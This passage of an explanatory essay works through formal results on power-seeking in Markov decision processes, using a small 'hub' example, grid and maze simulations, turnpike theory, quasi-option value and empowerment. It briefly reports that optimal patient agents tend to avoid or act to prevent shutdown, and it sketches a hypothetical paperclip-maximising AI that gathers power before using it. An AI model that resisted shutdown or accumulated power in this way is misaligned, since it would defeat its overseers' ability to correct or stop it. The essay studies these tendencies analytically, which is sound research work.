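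A less patient agent can gain POWER even without luck by moving to the hub, which brings more states within one move. As γ approaches 0, the POWER of the start approaches 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards, because only A and the hub are one move away. The hub's POWER is 3/4 at every γ.

### A random agent narrows more

If optimisation caused the narrowing, an agent that didn't optimise should keep more options. We can test this by comparing the random agent described above, which is given a reward function but ignores it, with a very patient optimal agent. The table shows averages over all draws and, for the random agent, over its random choices. "Best for own goal" is the highest reward per step that the agent could still get, by its own reward function, if it acted optimally from then on.

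| | Start | After one move | After two moves | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent: resting places in reach | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Random agent: resting places in reach | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Optimal agent: POWER | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Random agent: POWER | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Optimal agent: best for own goal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random agent: best for own goal | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

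After two moves, for example, the optimal agent is at the hub in a quarter of draws and can still reach three resting places. In the other three quarters, it is in a terminal state and can reach only one. The average number of resting places within reach is therefore 1.5.

The random agent narrows its options more than the optimal agent does on every measure. At each move from the hub it has a two in three chance of leaving, and it can't come back. The chance that it is still there after ten moves is about 1 in 39,000, and it is certain to reach a terminal state eventually. The optimal agent stays at the hub forever in the one draw in four where the hub has the highest reward.

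As in this example, a random agent eventually enters a terminal state, with probability 1, in any finite world where the agent can reach a terminal state from every other state. In such a world, there is a number N such that the random agent, wherever it starts, has at least a fixed chance p > 0 of entering a terminal state within N steps. Its chance of avoiding terminal states for k periods of N steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. An optimal agent can stay out of terminal states forever if the world allows it and its goal favours doing so.

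So the random agent narrows its options too. But the last two rows of the table show that it damages its prospects for its own goal as much as for any other, because its moves have nothing to do with its rewards, while the optimal agent loses only the ability to serve other goals.

The result depends partly on what "random" means. If the agent instead picks one fixed rule at random and follows it forever, it has two choices at the start and three at the hub, which makes six possible rules. Only one of these takes it to the hub and keeps it there, so it stays at the hub with probability 1/6, which is still less often than the optimal agent.

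Some agents that don't optimise for their rewards keep more options than the optimal agent. An agent that always goes to the hub and stays there can reach three resting places in every draw, twice the optimal agent's long-run average. But it collects only the hub's reward, which averages 1/2 per step. In the long run, the random agent also averages 1/2, while the optimal agent averages 4/5.

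## How do the discount rate and the horizon decide which effect appears?

A very patient agent goes to the hub in three quarters of draws, and a less patient one goes there less often. The hub example is small enough that we can calculate the exact difference.

### How often the agent enters the hub

Let a, h, b and c be the rewards of A, the hub, B and C, and let M be the highest of h, b and c. Counting from the first move, an agent that goes to A earns a at every step, or a/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that goes to the hub earns h once and then M at every later step, because it leaves for the better exit unless the hub itself pays more. Its total is h + γM/(1 − γ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ turns them into weighted averages of the reward per step:

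- going to A is worth a;
- going to the hub is worth (1 − γ)h + γM.

Since a is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below any number in that range is the number itself. The chance that the hub is the better first move is therefore the average of (1 − γ)h + γM. On average h is 1/2, and M, the highest of three uniform numbers, is 3/4. So the chance is

(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

The agent stays at the hub forever only if h is the highest of all four rewards. M then equals h, so going to the hub is worth h whatever the discount rate. The chance that the agent stays there forever is therefore 1/4 for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The rest of the table follows by subtraction, and its first and last rows are limits.

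| γ | Goes to the hub | Stays there forever | Passes through to B or C | Goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

More patient agents enter the option-rich state more often, but the additional agents that enter it all continue to B or C. The share of all entering agents that later leave therefore rises from a half to two thirds.

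The last two columns add up to 3/4 in every row, so the agent ends up in a terminal state in three quarters of draws at every discount rate. Patience changes which terminal state the agent reaches and how soon. After one move, the agent can reach 2 + γ/2 resting places on average. After two moves it can reach 1.5 on average, whatever γ is, so in this world patience delays narrowing but does not reduce it.

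For a single goal, the optimal choice changes at one discount rate. In the draw where A has a reward of 0.6, the hub 0.2, B 0.9 and C 0.4, going to the hub is worth 0.2 + 0.7γ, which exceeds 0.6 once γ passes 4/7. Turner and colleagues call such a change an optimal policy shift, and show that shifts can occur only where an agent may have to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. In the hub example, these are the draws where h < a < M, a quarter of the total. Each shifts once, from A to the hub. At γ = 0.9, only 2.5% of all draws have yet to shift.

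The line from 1/2 to 3/4 is straight because the distribution is uniform, but its two ends depend only on which reward is highest. Between the ends, the sizes of the rewards matter. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the hub is favoured in 12 of the 24 assignments when γ is below 1/3, 14 when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, 16 when it is between 1/2 and 2/3, and 18 when it is above 2/3. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, the number reaches 18 at a γ of only about 0.002, because even a very impatient agent will take a detour for a reward that large.

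### Three cases of the discount rate

Turner's blog post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* divides the results for rewards drawn independently from the same distribution into three cases. He later replaced the post with a revised account, but the division fits the hub example well.

At γ = 0, in a deterministic world, there is no tendency. The agent compares only the rewards of the states one move away, and each of these is equally likely to be the highest. In a stochastic world, even an agent with no foresight can be slightly biased against gambles. For example, if two actions lead to known states and a third leads to one of two other states with equal probability, the third action's expected reward is an average of two draws. Averages are less often extreme, so with uniform rewards the third action is the best in 7/24 of cases (about 29%) instead of a third.

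At γ = 0, the hub still has a POWER of 3/4 and A has 1/2, as they do at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues prove that at γ = 0, when moves are deterministic, the action that seeks the most POWER leads to the state with the most next states. Going to the hub therefore counts as power-seeking even for an agent that is no more likely to go there than to A, so at this discount rate POWER describes the agent's position but doesn't predict its action.

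For γ strictly between 0 and 1, the agent is more likely to go where it has strictly more options, in the sense of the copy argument, but this tendency can be weak. In the example, if the hub gives access to n resting places, itself included, the chance of going there is 1/2 + γ(n/(n + 1) − 1/2). This stays below 1/2 + γ/2 however large n is, so an agent with γ = 0.5 will skip the hub in more than a quarter of draws even if n is a million. Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which one branch leads to a single final state and the other leads to two through an intermediate state. The second branch is optimal with probability (3 + γ)/6, which rises from a half to two thirds as γ goes from 0 to 1.

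Distance also weakens the tendency to head for the hub. If a corridor of ℓ extra states separates the start from the hub, each with its own random reward and only one next state, the chance of setting out for the hub is 1/2 + γ^(ℓ+1)/4. With ten extra states, this chance is 0.72 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.58 at γ = 0.9.

At γ = 1 (meaning the limit as γ approaches 1), the distance to a final state no longer matters, and the agent tends towards the larger set of final states. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. The agent can settle in any of eleven states, one of which represents shutdown. Each is equally likely to be the best place to settle, so very patient agents avoid shutdown in 10/11 of draws. They add that if the agent will be shut down unless it acts to prevent this, doing so is optimal in the same share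 of draws, however complicated the action is.

That last claim holds only in the limit as γ approaches 1. At any fixed γ below 1, a long enough preventive effort removes nearly all of the advantage, just as a long enough corridor does. Designers partly control how close real agents come to this limit. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) treat the discount rate as a design choice that sets an agent's planning horizon. Their results suggest that a shorter horizon can be better, especially when the agent sees only part of the world's state.

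### Why a perfectly patient agent cannot gain POWER

A perfectly patient agent can gain POWER only by luck, although the word "seeking" suggests that an agent ends up with more power than it had. Turner and colleagues prove that if such an agent can stay where it is, staying seeks at least as much POWER as any other action.

The argument from shrinking reachable sets covers only worlds without chance, but the general proof is also short:

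1. Fix a reward function, and let g(s) be the highest long-run average reward the agent can get from state s.
2. One thing it can do from s is take some action and then play optimally from wherever it lands. A single step has no weight in an unlimited average, so this plan is worth the expected value of g at the next state.
3. Since g(s) is the best over all plans, it is at least as high as that expected value.
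4. This holds for every reward function, so it also holds for the average over reward functions, and at γ = 1 that average is POWER.

For a perfectly patient agent, "seeking power" therefore means losing as little POWER as possible. From the start of the hub example, moving to the hub is the power-seeking action because it lowers POWER by only 1/20 of a unit, while moving to A lowers it by 3/10.

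At γ = 1, the years spent earning a fortune don't affect POWER, so a person who could one day be rich already has all the POWER that the money would bring. This differs greatly from the everyday idea of power, which grows as someone accumulates money and influence.

### How POWER can rise when the agent is less patient

When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less, so an agent can gain POWER by getting closer to its options. In a corridor state whose only exit leads to the hub, the agent must collect the hub's reward before it gets the best of three options, so the corridor's POWER is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. The hub's POWER is 3/4, so moving from the corridor to the hub raises the agent's POWER by (1 − γ)/4, which is 0.125 at γ = 0.5 and 0.025 at γ = 0.9.

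The corridor's POWER has the same formula as the chance of going to the hub from the start. POWER here is the average of (1 − γ)h + γM, which is what the agent gets by going through the hub. With uniform rewards, that average is also the chance that this route beats A.

Turner and colleagues give a general rule for how forced waiting affects POWER. If the agent must make ℓ moves without any choices, its POWER at the start is a weighted average of the mean reward, with weight 1 − γ^ℓ, and its POWER after those moves, with weight γ^ℓ. Waiting can therefore reverse the ranking of two states. In one of their examples, the first state leads to three terminal states after a one-step wait, while the second leads to two immediately. The second state has more POWER than the first when γ is below 2/3, and less when γ is above 2/3.

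They also prove a lower bound on the POWER of a state in terms of the states that follow it. Rearranged, it limits how much an agent can expect to gain in one move:

expected gain ≤ (1 − γ) × (expected POWER after the move − mean reward).

The corridor reaches this limit. With uniform rewards, the right-hand side is always below (1 − γ)/2, so at γ = 0.99 no single move can raise POWER by as much as 0.005 in expectation. As γ approaches 1, the limit shrinks to zero, which matches the result for the perfectly patient agent.

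In the hub example, the agent can also go to A from the start, so the start isn't a corridor. Its POWER is 2/3 + (γ + γ²)/15, the average of the larger of a and (1 − γ)h + γM. The table follows an agent that goes through the hub to B.

| γ | POWER at the start | At the hub | At B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

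Below γ ≈ 0.72, the agent gains POWER on the first move and loses it on the second. Above that, it loses POWER on both. The moves and the reachable states are the same in every row, so whether the agent "gains power" by going to the hub depends only on how it weighs the future. Turner and colleagues say that an agent that gains POWER and then gives it up is like a consumer who earns money in order to spend it.

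### POWER on grids and in mazes

In *Summary of the sequence*, Harris reports POWER calculations for larger worlds, made at the company Gladstone AI with help from Simon Suo. The worlds are grids in which the agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay put. Each cell's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, finds the optimal policy for each sampled set of rewards. Averaging the results over many samples gives each cell's POWER.

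The smallest world is a grid of three cells by three. The centre has more POWER than a corner because the agent may need four moves to reach its best cell from a corner, but never more than two from the centre. The two extremes of γ need no simulation. Near γ = 0, only the cells within one move count. There are three of these from a corner, four from the middle of a side and five from the centre, so the POWER values are 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. Near γ = 1, every cell has a POWER of 9/10 because the agent can reach all nine cells from anywhere.

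In the maze, a short-sighted agent's POWER (γ = 0.01) depends on its immediate surroundings. It is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it is about the same at every junction. A far-sighted agent's POWER (γ = 0.99) is highest in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with four options each. From the first, the agent may need at least ten moves to reach the best cell, and from the second it needs no more than seven. The short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at both, while the far-sighted agent has more at the second. The same pattern appeared in an irregular grid of 220 cells, with γ = 0.1 for the short-sighted agent and 0.99 for the far-sighted one.

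Harris describes this as POWER becoming concentrated in fewer states as the planning horizon grows. He says the comparison is relative, and the absolute differences are small. By the limit on gains, two neighbouring cells at γ = 0.99 differ in POWER by less than 0.005. At γ near 0, a dead end with two options has a POWER of 2/3 and a corridor cell next to it has 3/4. The far-sighted agent's map therefore has a clear peak in the middle, but it is much lower than the differences between neighbouring cells on the short-sighted agent's map. In worlds like these, where the agent can always go back, a very patient agent gains little from being in one cell rather than another.

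He also says that POWER itself always rises with the planning horizon. This is true on his grids, where the agent can stay in any cell, but the earlier example of a state that sends the agent straight back shows that it isn't true everywhere.

In a reply to a reader, Harris sketched what this might mean for a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would first build up POWER by heading for states that would be just as useful for making thumbtacks or safety pins. It would then use up all its POWER making paperclips. Harris called the story hypothetical and suggested testing it by plotting an agent's POWER at each state along its route to see whether it first rises and then falls.

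The table for the hub example is a small version of that experiment, and it only partly supports the story. At γ = 0.5, POWER rises and then falls, as he expected, but at γ = 0.9 it falls from the start. A more patient agent does have an accumulation phase if its journey is long enough. With γ = 0.99 and a corridor of fifty moves before the hub, POWER climbs from 0.65 to 0.75. The accumulation phase therefore appears when the options are far away compared with the agent's planning horizon. The story's end point also needs correcting, because POWER never falls below the mean reward. A finished paperclip maker would be left with 1/2 on this scale, the same as an agent that had been shut down.

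### A deadline instead of a discount rate

Suppose the agent doesn't discount at all, but only the first T rewards after it leaves the start count. Going to A earns T × a. Going to the hub earns h + (T − 1)M. Dividing both by T gives the same comparison as before, with 1/T in place of 1 − γ. The chance that going to the hub is optimal is therefore

1/2 + (1 − 1/T)/4.

The chance is 0.5 when the number of rewards, T, is one, 0.625 when it is two and 0.725 when it is ten. Discount rates of γ = 0, 0.5 and 0.9 give the same three values, so T has the same effect here as 1/(1 − γ).

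*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) mentions in passing a standard interpretation of discounting that is behind this. An agent with discount rate γ behaves like an agent that doesn't discount but whose world ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. Such a world lasts for 1/(1 − γ) rewards on average, so a discount rate of 0.9 is like an unknown deadline with an average of ten rewards.

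Unlike an unknown deadline, a known one can put an option completely out of reach. With ten rewards left and a corridor of ten extra states before the hub, the agent will never use the exits, and the chance that it sets out for the hub is exactly 1/2. With an unknown deadline and γ = 0.9, that chance is 0.58, because the world might last long enough for the agent to use them.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies this feature of deadlines to a theoretical agent that maximises reward only within its current episode. The agent works in a sealed room that no information can leave until the episode ends, so power over the outside world would come too late to earn it any reward.

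The second difference is that a known deadline gets closer, so an agent with a deadline may choose differently in the same state later on. The agent with a fixed γ faces the same problem every time it is in a given state, so it never has a reason to change its choice there.

A commenter on Harris's post asked whether people can only lose power over a finite life, which would make babies more powerful than adults. Harris agreed with the reasoning and proposed testing it by sending the agent to an inescapable "death" state after a fixed number of turns. The answer depends on how one measures power. The set of states a person can still reach before death shrinks, as does the total reward still available if rewards are never negative. But the average reward per remaining step can rise, just as an adult who has finished training may have fewer years left than a baby but be able to do more with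 each of them. An agent that acts optimally can expect 0.725 per step when it is in the corridor with ten rewards left, and 0.75 per step once it has reached the hub with nine left.

### When the narrowing happens

In the hub example as it stands, an optimal agent that is going to leave the hub leaves at once, because B gives more reward and the agent loses b − h for each step it delays. A longer deadline or a higher γ makes the agent more willing to pass through a hub with low reward, but neither gives it more reason to stay there.

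Suppose that only the state the agent occupies at the deadline counts. The agent then loses nothing by waiting, and it can stay at the hub with both exits open until the last move. If it has at least two moves, it goes to the hub in three quarters of draws, however far away the deadline is. When B is best, leaving immediately and leaving at the last moment are both optimal, so the goal alone doesn't determine when the agent leaves. It has a reason to leave early if there is even a small risk that the exit will close, and a reason to wait if it might learn something about the exits.

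The agent strictly prefers to wait if the hub gives more reward along the way and another state gives more at the end. Suppose the hub gives a reward of 0.2 per step, B and C each give 0.1, and being in B at the deadline gives a bonus of 5. With a hundred steps to go, an optimal agent stays at the hub until the last possible move, because each step there gives 0.1 more than a step in B. A second agent, whose bonus is for being in C, does the same until that move.

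Both agents keep their options open for most of the run, and an observer could not tell them apart during that time. At the end, each gives up every state except one. The option-keeping claim is therefore true of almost every moment of the run, while the narrowing claim is true of the outcome. When there is a deadline, seeing an agent keep its options open for a long time is weak evidence that it will continue to do so.

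### Turnpike theory

Economists have studied this pattern since the middle of the twentieth century, in models of how an economy should build up capital to reach a given end point. The pattern is named after the turnpike, a type of toll road. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* explains that a turnpike is fast but rarely runs exactly from our starting point to our destination, so the best route is to join it soon after setting out and leave it near the destination. In growth models, the turnpike is the path that would be best if there were no end date. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler, 1970) summarises the classical result that long, efficient paths of accumulation stay near a path of maximal balanced growth most of the time. *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie, 1976) proves turnpike theorems for models that change over time, without requiring a balanced path to exist.

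Piunovskiy states the theorem for Markov decision processes, the same kind of model that Turner and colleagues use. The agent has T steps, a discount rate below 1, and an extra reward at the end that depends on its final state. Under the theorem, there is a number K such that, whenever more than K steps remain, every optimal action would also be optimal if the number of steps were unlimited. The agent has to take account of the end only when K or fewer steps remain. The smallest such K is called the turnpike integer.

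Piunovskiy uses Δ for the smallest loss from taking a non-optimal action in the unlimited problem. The proof compares Δ with the difference in value between the problem with k steps left and the unlimited problem. Each extra step multiplies this difference by at most γ. Once the difference is below Δ/2, a non-optimal action cannot be best, because it loses at least Δ in the unlimited problem and limiting the steps changes the comparison between two actions by less than Δ.

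A larger final reward can therefore influence choices further from the end, but this distance grows only logarithmically with the reward. Making a very large final reward ten times larger adds about 22 steps to the bound on K at γ = 0.9, and about 229 at γ = 0.99. The bound can be much too high. In the example with the bonus of 5, the agent needs to leave the hub only on the last move, however large the bonus is.

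The theorem is limited in two ways. First, if several actions are optimal in the unlimited problem, the theorem doesn't determine which of them a finite agent will choose, and a particular one may be wrong for every finite T. Second, for agents that don't discount, Piunovskiy's turnpike theorem assumes that the value of one more step becomes the same from every state as the horizon grows. This assumption is natural when the agent can always get back to the best course. It fails in the hub example, where one more step is worth 0.6 to an agent in A and 0.9 to an agent in B, and neither can move. The early choice between A and the hub still becomes fixed as T grows, but this theorem doesn't guarantee that.

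Turner and colleagues cite turnpike theory as related work. In both cases, agents with different destinations share a long early course and separate near the end, but they share it for different reasons. In turnpike theory, the agents have the same reward at each step and differ only in their reward for the final state. They stay on the turnpike because it gives the most reward along the way, even though it might have just one exit. In the power-seeking theorems, the agents' rewards can differ in every state, and most of them go to the hub because it leads to more places. An agent that stays on a turnpike for a long time may therefore be keeping its options open, or it may just be collecting the high reward there.

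## When are options worth keeping for their own sake, and when only as means?

We can learn more about whether an agent values the exits by finding out how much it would give up to stop someone from removing one. Seeing it stay at the hub isn't enough to tell.

In the draw where A has a reward of 0.6, the hub 0.2, B 0.9 and C 0.4, an optimal agent with γ = 0.9 goes through the hub to B and gets a total discounted reward of 8.3. It would do the same without A and C, so it would give up no reward to keep them. Any agent that knows its rewards and can predict the results of its actions would likewise give up nothing to keep options it won't use, because removing them doesn't change which option is best.

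A very patient agent goes to the hub under 18 of the 24 assignments of four distinct rewards. It goes because the one place it wants is the hub or lies behind it, and it doesn't value having several places to go under any of the 24 assignments. The tendency that Turner and colleagues prove is a pattern across goals, so it can exist even if no agent cares about options.

This argument works only if the world is predictable. Suppose the exit to B jams half the time, and the agent finds out only when it reaches the hub. If the exit is jammed, a very patient agent falls back on C, so going to the hub is worth 0.65 per step on average, which is more than the 0.6 at A. Without C, it would have to fall back on the hub's 0.2, and the average would be 0.55, so it would go to A instead. C is therefore worth 0.05 per step to the agent even though it prefers B, but only because of what it expects to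 gain by using C when the exit to B is jammed.

### An agent that will learn its goal

POWER averages the best result attainable from a state under each reward function, so it measures what the state is worth to an agent that learns its goal only on arriving there.

Suppose the agent leaves the start knowing only that the rewards are independent and uniform. It learns all of them after its first move. That move brings one reward that it couldn't foresee, worth 1/2 on average, and then whatever it can get from the new state once it knows its goal. Per step, a move is worth

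(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × POWER of the new state.

Going to A is worth 1/2, and going to the hub is worth 1/2 + γ/4. The hub is better for every γ above 0, so this agent always goes there. Agents that know their rewards go to the hub in at most three quarters of draws. The world and the distribution of rewards are the same in both cases, which differ only in when the agent learns its goal.

The agent that is waiting to learn its goal also has a reason to stay at the hub. If it collects the hub's reward k times before it can act on what it learns, going to the hub is worth 1/2 + γᵏ/4, which is still more than 1/2. Once it has learnt its goal, it leaves the hub in two thirds of cases.

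If the news never comes, every route is worth 1/2 and the exits add no value. An agent that will always be uncertain about its goal has no more use for options than one that is certain. Options become valuable when the agent can learn something in time to act on it.

### Quasi-option value

Economists reached the same result by studying land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year introduced what is now called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

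Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. An owner can develop a piece of land now or leave it wild for one period and then decide. Development is permanent. The future benefits of both uses are uncertain, but the owner will know them by the start of the second period. Let W be the second-period benefit of wild land and D the benefit of developed land. The quasi-option value is

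E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]),

where E means the expected value. The first term is for an owner who learns W and D and then chooses, and the second is for one who has to choose on averages alone. The difference can't be negative, because an informed owner can always make the choice that an uninformed one would have made.

For example, suppose committing gives an agent a reward of 0.6 in each of two periods. Waiting gives it 0.5 in the first period and, in the second, a choice between 0.6 and an alternative that turns out to be worth 0 or 1 with equal chance.

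| | First period | Second period, on average | Total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.14 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.04 |
| Wait and learn | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.22 |

The 0.8 is the average of 1, which the agent gets when the alternative is good, and 0.6, which it gets otherwise. Learning is therefore worth 0.2γ. Waiting loses 0.1 in the first period, so it is the better choice if γ exceeds 0.5.

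The agent compares only averages, so none of this depends on a dislike of risk. It does depend on how much difference the news could make. If the alternative were worth 0.3 or 0.7, its average would still be 0.5, but learning would be worth only 0.05γ, and no γ would justify waiting. If it were worth 0.45 or 0.55, learning would be worth nothing, because the agent would take the 0.6 either way.

Fisher shows that in the standard economic theory of a firm deciding whether to build a factory, the same formula gives the value of postponing the investment. He adds that being able to wait is valuable only if the owner learns something by waiting, and that this information is valuable only if the owner can still act on it.

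Whether waiting helps also depends on how the information arrives. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information comes with time whether or not anyone develops the land. An agent at the hub that could learn about B only by going there would gain nothing by waiting.

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, concludes from Arrow and Fisher's work that standard expected-value optimisation systematically undervalues flexibility and commits too early, because it treats a decision as a single calculation. This is true of an optimiser that replaces every uncertain quantity with its average before choosing. At γ = 0.9, such an optimiser compares 1.14 with 1.04 and commits. But an optimiser that allows for its own later choices will wait, because the expected value of waiting is 1.22, as the last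 row shows. Fisher describes the averaging shortcut as a mistake that generations of cost-benefit analysts have made, including himself. The error comes from leaving out future learning, not from optimising expected value.

### Inferring uncertainty from a taste for flexibility

If learning makes options valuable, we might be able to infer that an agent that gives something up to keep options open expects to learn something. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies how far this inference is justified. It considers a person who chooses between menus, or sets of objects, and will later pick one object from the chosen menu.

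Someone who knows what they will want values a menu only for its best item, so to them the menu {B, C} is exactly as good as the better of {B} and {C}. Someone with a preference for flexibility ranks every menu at least as high as its subsets, and may strictly prefer {B, C} to both {B} and {C}.

Kreps needs one more condition. If adding some items to a menu brings no gain, then adding them after the menu has grown must bring no gain either. When the number of items is finite, a ranking of menus meets both conditions exactly when someone could produce it as follows. List a finite number of possible future tastes, and give each item a score under each taste. The value of a menu x is then

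v(x) = the sum, over all tastes s, of the highest score U(item, s) in the menu.

For B and C, two tastes are enough. Under one, B scores 1 and C scores 0, and under the other the scores are reversed. Each item alone is then worth 1, and the pair is worth 2.

The average optimal value that underlies POWER has the same form. The tastes are reward functions, the items are visit distributions, and the average is a weighted sum. Kreps's theorem therefore implies that any preference for flexibility that meets his conditions looks like a concern for doing well under many possible goals.

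But an agent can choose as if it were uncertain about its future tastes without being uncertain. Suppose an agent likes having options for their own sake and ranks menus only by how many items they contain. Give it one imaginary taste for each item, under which that item scores 1 and all the others score 0. If we take a menu's highest score under each taste and add these up, we get the number of items in the menu. The agent therefore chooses between menus exactly as it would if it expected to want a single item and had no idea which.

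Other representations weaken the inference further. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that whenever someone ranks every menu at least as high as its subsets, we can also describe them as extremely pessimistic about their own future tastes. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that existing representations can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is, because doubling all the scores under one taste and halving its probability leaves the weighted sum unchanged. He addresses this by observing how choices between menus change when the person receives information.

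Telling an agent at the hub that B is the best place for its goal also helps to distinguish the motives. If it wanted the exits because it was uncertain, it should leave for B and stop giving anything up to keep C available. If it likes having exits, it should stay at the hub and keep making that sacrifice.

### Agents that value options as such

The simplest agent of this kind has POWER itself as its reward, which is 3/4 at the hub and 1/2 at A, B and C. It goes to the hub and stays there, because leaving would lower its reward by 1/4 per step. It never uses the exits, but removing them would reduce its reward to 1/2, whereas an agent that knows an ordinary goal loses nothing when unused options disappear.

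The preference can also be partial, as when the agent's reward is its ordinary reward plus λ times POWER. In the draw above, leaving for B gains 0.7 of ordinary reward per step and loses λ/4, so the agent stays at the hub if λ is above 2.8. If λ is above 4, it stays for every draw, because two ordinary rewards cannot differ by more than 1.

The power-seeking theorems do not imply that agents will have such a goal. A reward of 3/4 at the hub and 1/2 elsewhere is one of many possible reward functions. Its highest value could be assigned to any of the four resting places, and a very patient agent stays at the hub in only one of those four cases.

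Some researchers have proposed the pursuit of options as a general motive for living things and machines. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". Nobody could follow this maxim literally for long, because the set of states an agent can eventually reach never grows. The maxim makes more sense if "choices" means the options available within a fixed number of steps.

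Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the most information an agent could send from its actuators, through the world, to its own sensors n steps later. Their examples of things that give an agent options include sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, and they compare calculating it to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body.

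According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, an agent that maximises empowerment in a deterministic, fully observable world goes to the state from which it can reach the most states in a set number of actions. With one action, that state is the hub, where empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, compared with 0 at A, B or C. The agent goes there and stays, just as it does when its reward is POWER.

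Empowerment counts outcomes regardless of whether anyone could want them. If we add a panel of eight light switches to A, an agent there can choose any of 256 patterns of lights at each step. Its one-step empowerment at A is then 8 bits, and an agent that maximises empowerment will go there even if the lights are useless.

POWER avoids this only if we choose the goals well. If each pattern has its own independent uniform reward, A's POWER is 256/257, above the hub's 3/4. If all the goals ignore the lights, A's POWER is again 1/2. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a general version of the problem in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They compare empowerment with a measure built from a person's chances of achieving each goal in a given list. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment can choose a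 control panel that gives the person wide influence over irrelevant things instead of one that would let them achieve every goal on the list.

### Agents that value using their options

An agent could also value the variety of what it actually does. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) proposes the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to take as varied a path through actions and states as possible. Food and other rewards are useful because they let it keep moving.

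At each step, the agent earns the entropy of its choice of action, which measures how unpredictable that choice is. It can also earn a reward, weighted by β, for the unpredictability of what happens next. A state where the only action is "stay" offers no further entropy, so its value is 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that their agents therefore naturally avoid such absorbing states, including death, and that the principle thus contains a survival instinct.

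We can apply their equations to the hub example, where moves have certain results and only the choice of action counts. If choices have a weight of 1, the hub's value V satisfies

V = ln(e^(γV) + 2).

The three terms inside the logarithm, e^(γV), 1 and 1, are the weights of staying, going to B and going to C. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to its weight.

| γ | Chance of going to the hub from the start | Chance of leaving the hub at each step |
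|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

At every γ below 1, the agent is certain to leave the hub eventually and get trapped in B or C. A more patient agent only postpones this. The survival instinct is therefore limited, because the agent values unpredictability and completely avoiding an exit would make its behaviour more predictable. An agent that maximises empowerment, by contrast, keeps its options for ever because it never uses them.

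The result also depends on what counts as an action. If A had two actions that both kept the agent there, the agent could choose between them at random for ever. At γ = 0.9, A would be worth 6.9 and the hub 2.3. Empowerment at A would still be 0, since both actions have the same result.

A small change to the formula removes the agent's preference for states with more actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that this happens when the agent is rewarded for staying close to a uniformly random policy instead of for entropy itself. In the hub example, this agent behaves exactly like the random agent, which narrowed its options more than the optimal agent did.

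Their own simulations use richer worlds, including one where an agent lives in four rooms, each with a food source, and needs energy to move. The agent that follows their principle stores up energy, visits all four rooms and heads almost directly for food when its energy runs low. An agent that maximises food stays near one food source most of the time, and a random walker dies before it has seen much. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that are unsure which state they are in, and finds a similar switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on the agent's energy and beliefs.

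In another simulation, moves in one of the rooms have random results. As β increases, the agent is more attracted to this room, even though it has little control over what happens there, so the variety doesn't amount to having options.

### Reasons to close options

An extra option can also do harm. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow mentions two ordinary drawbacks: more options take longer to consider, and having more choices than other people can cause resentment. Three further reasons an option can do harm depend on what other people, or the agent itself, will do later.

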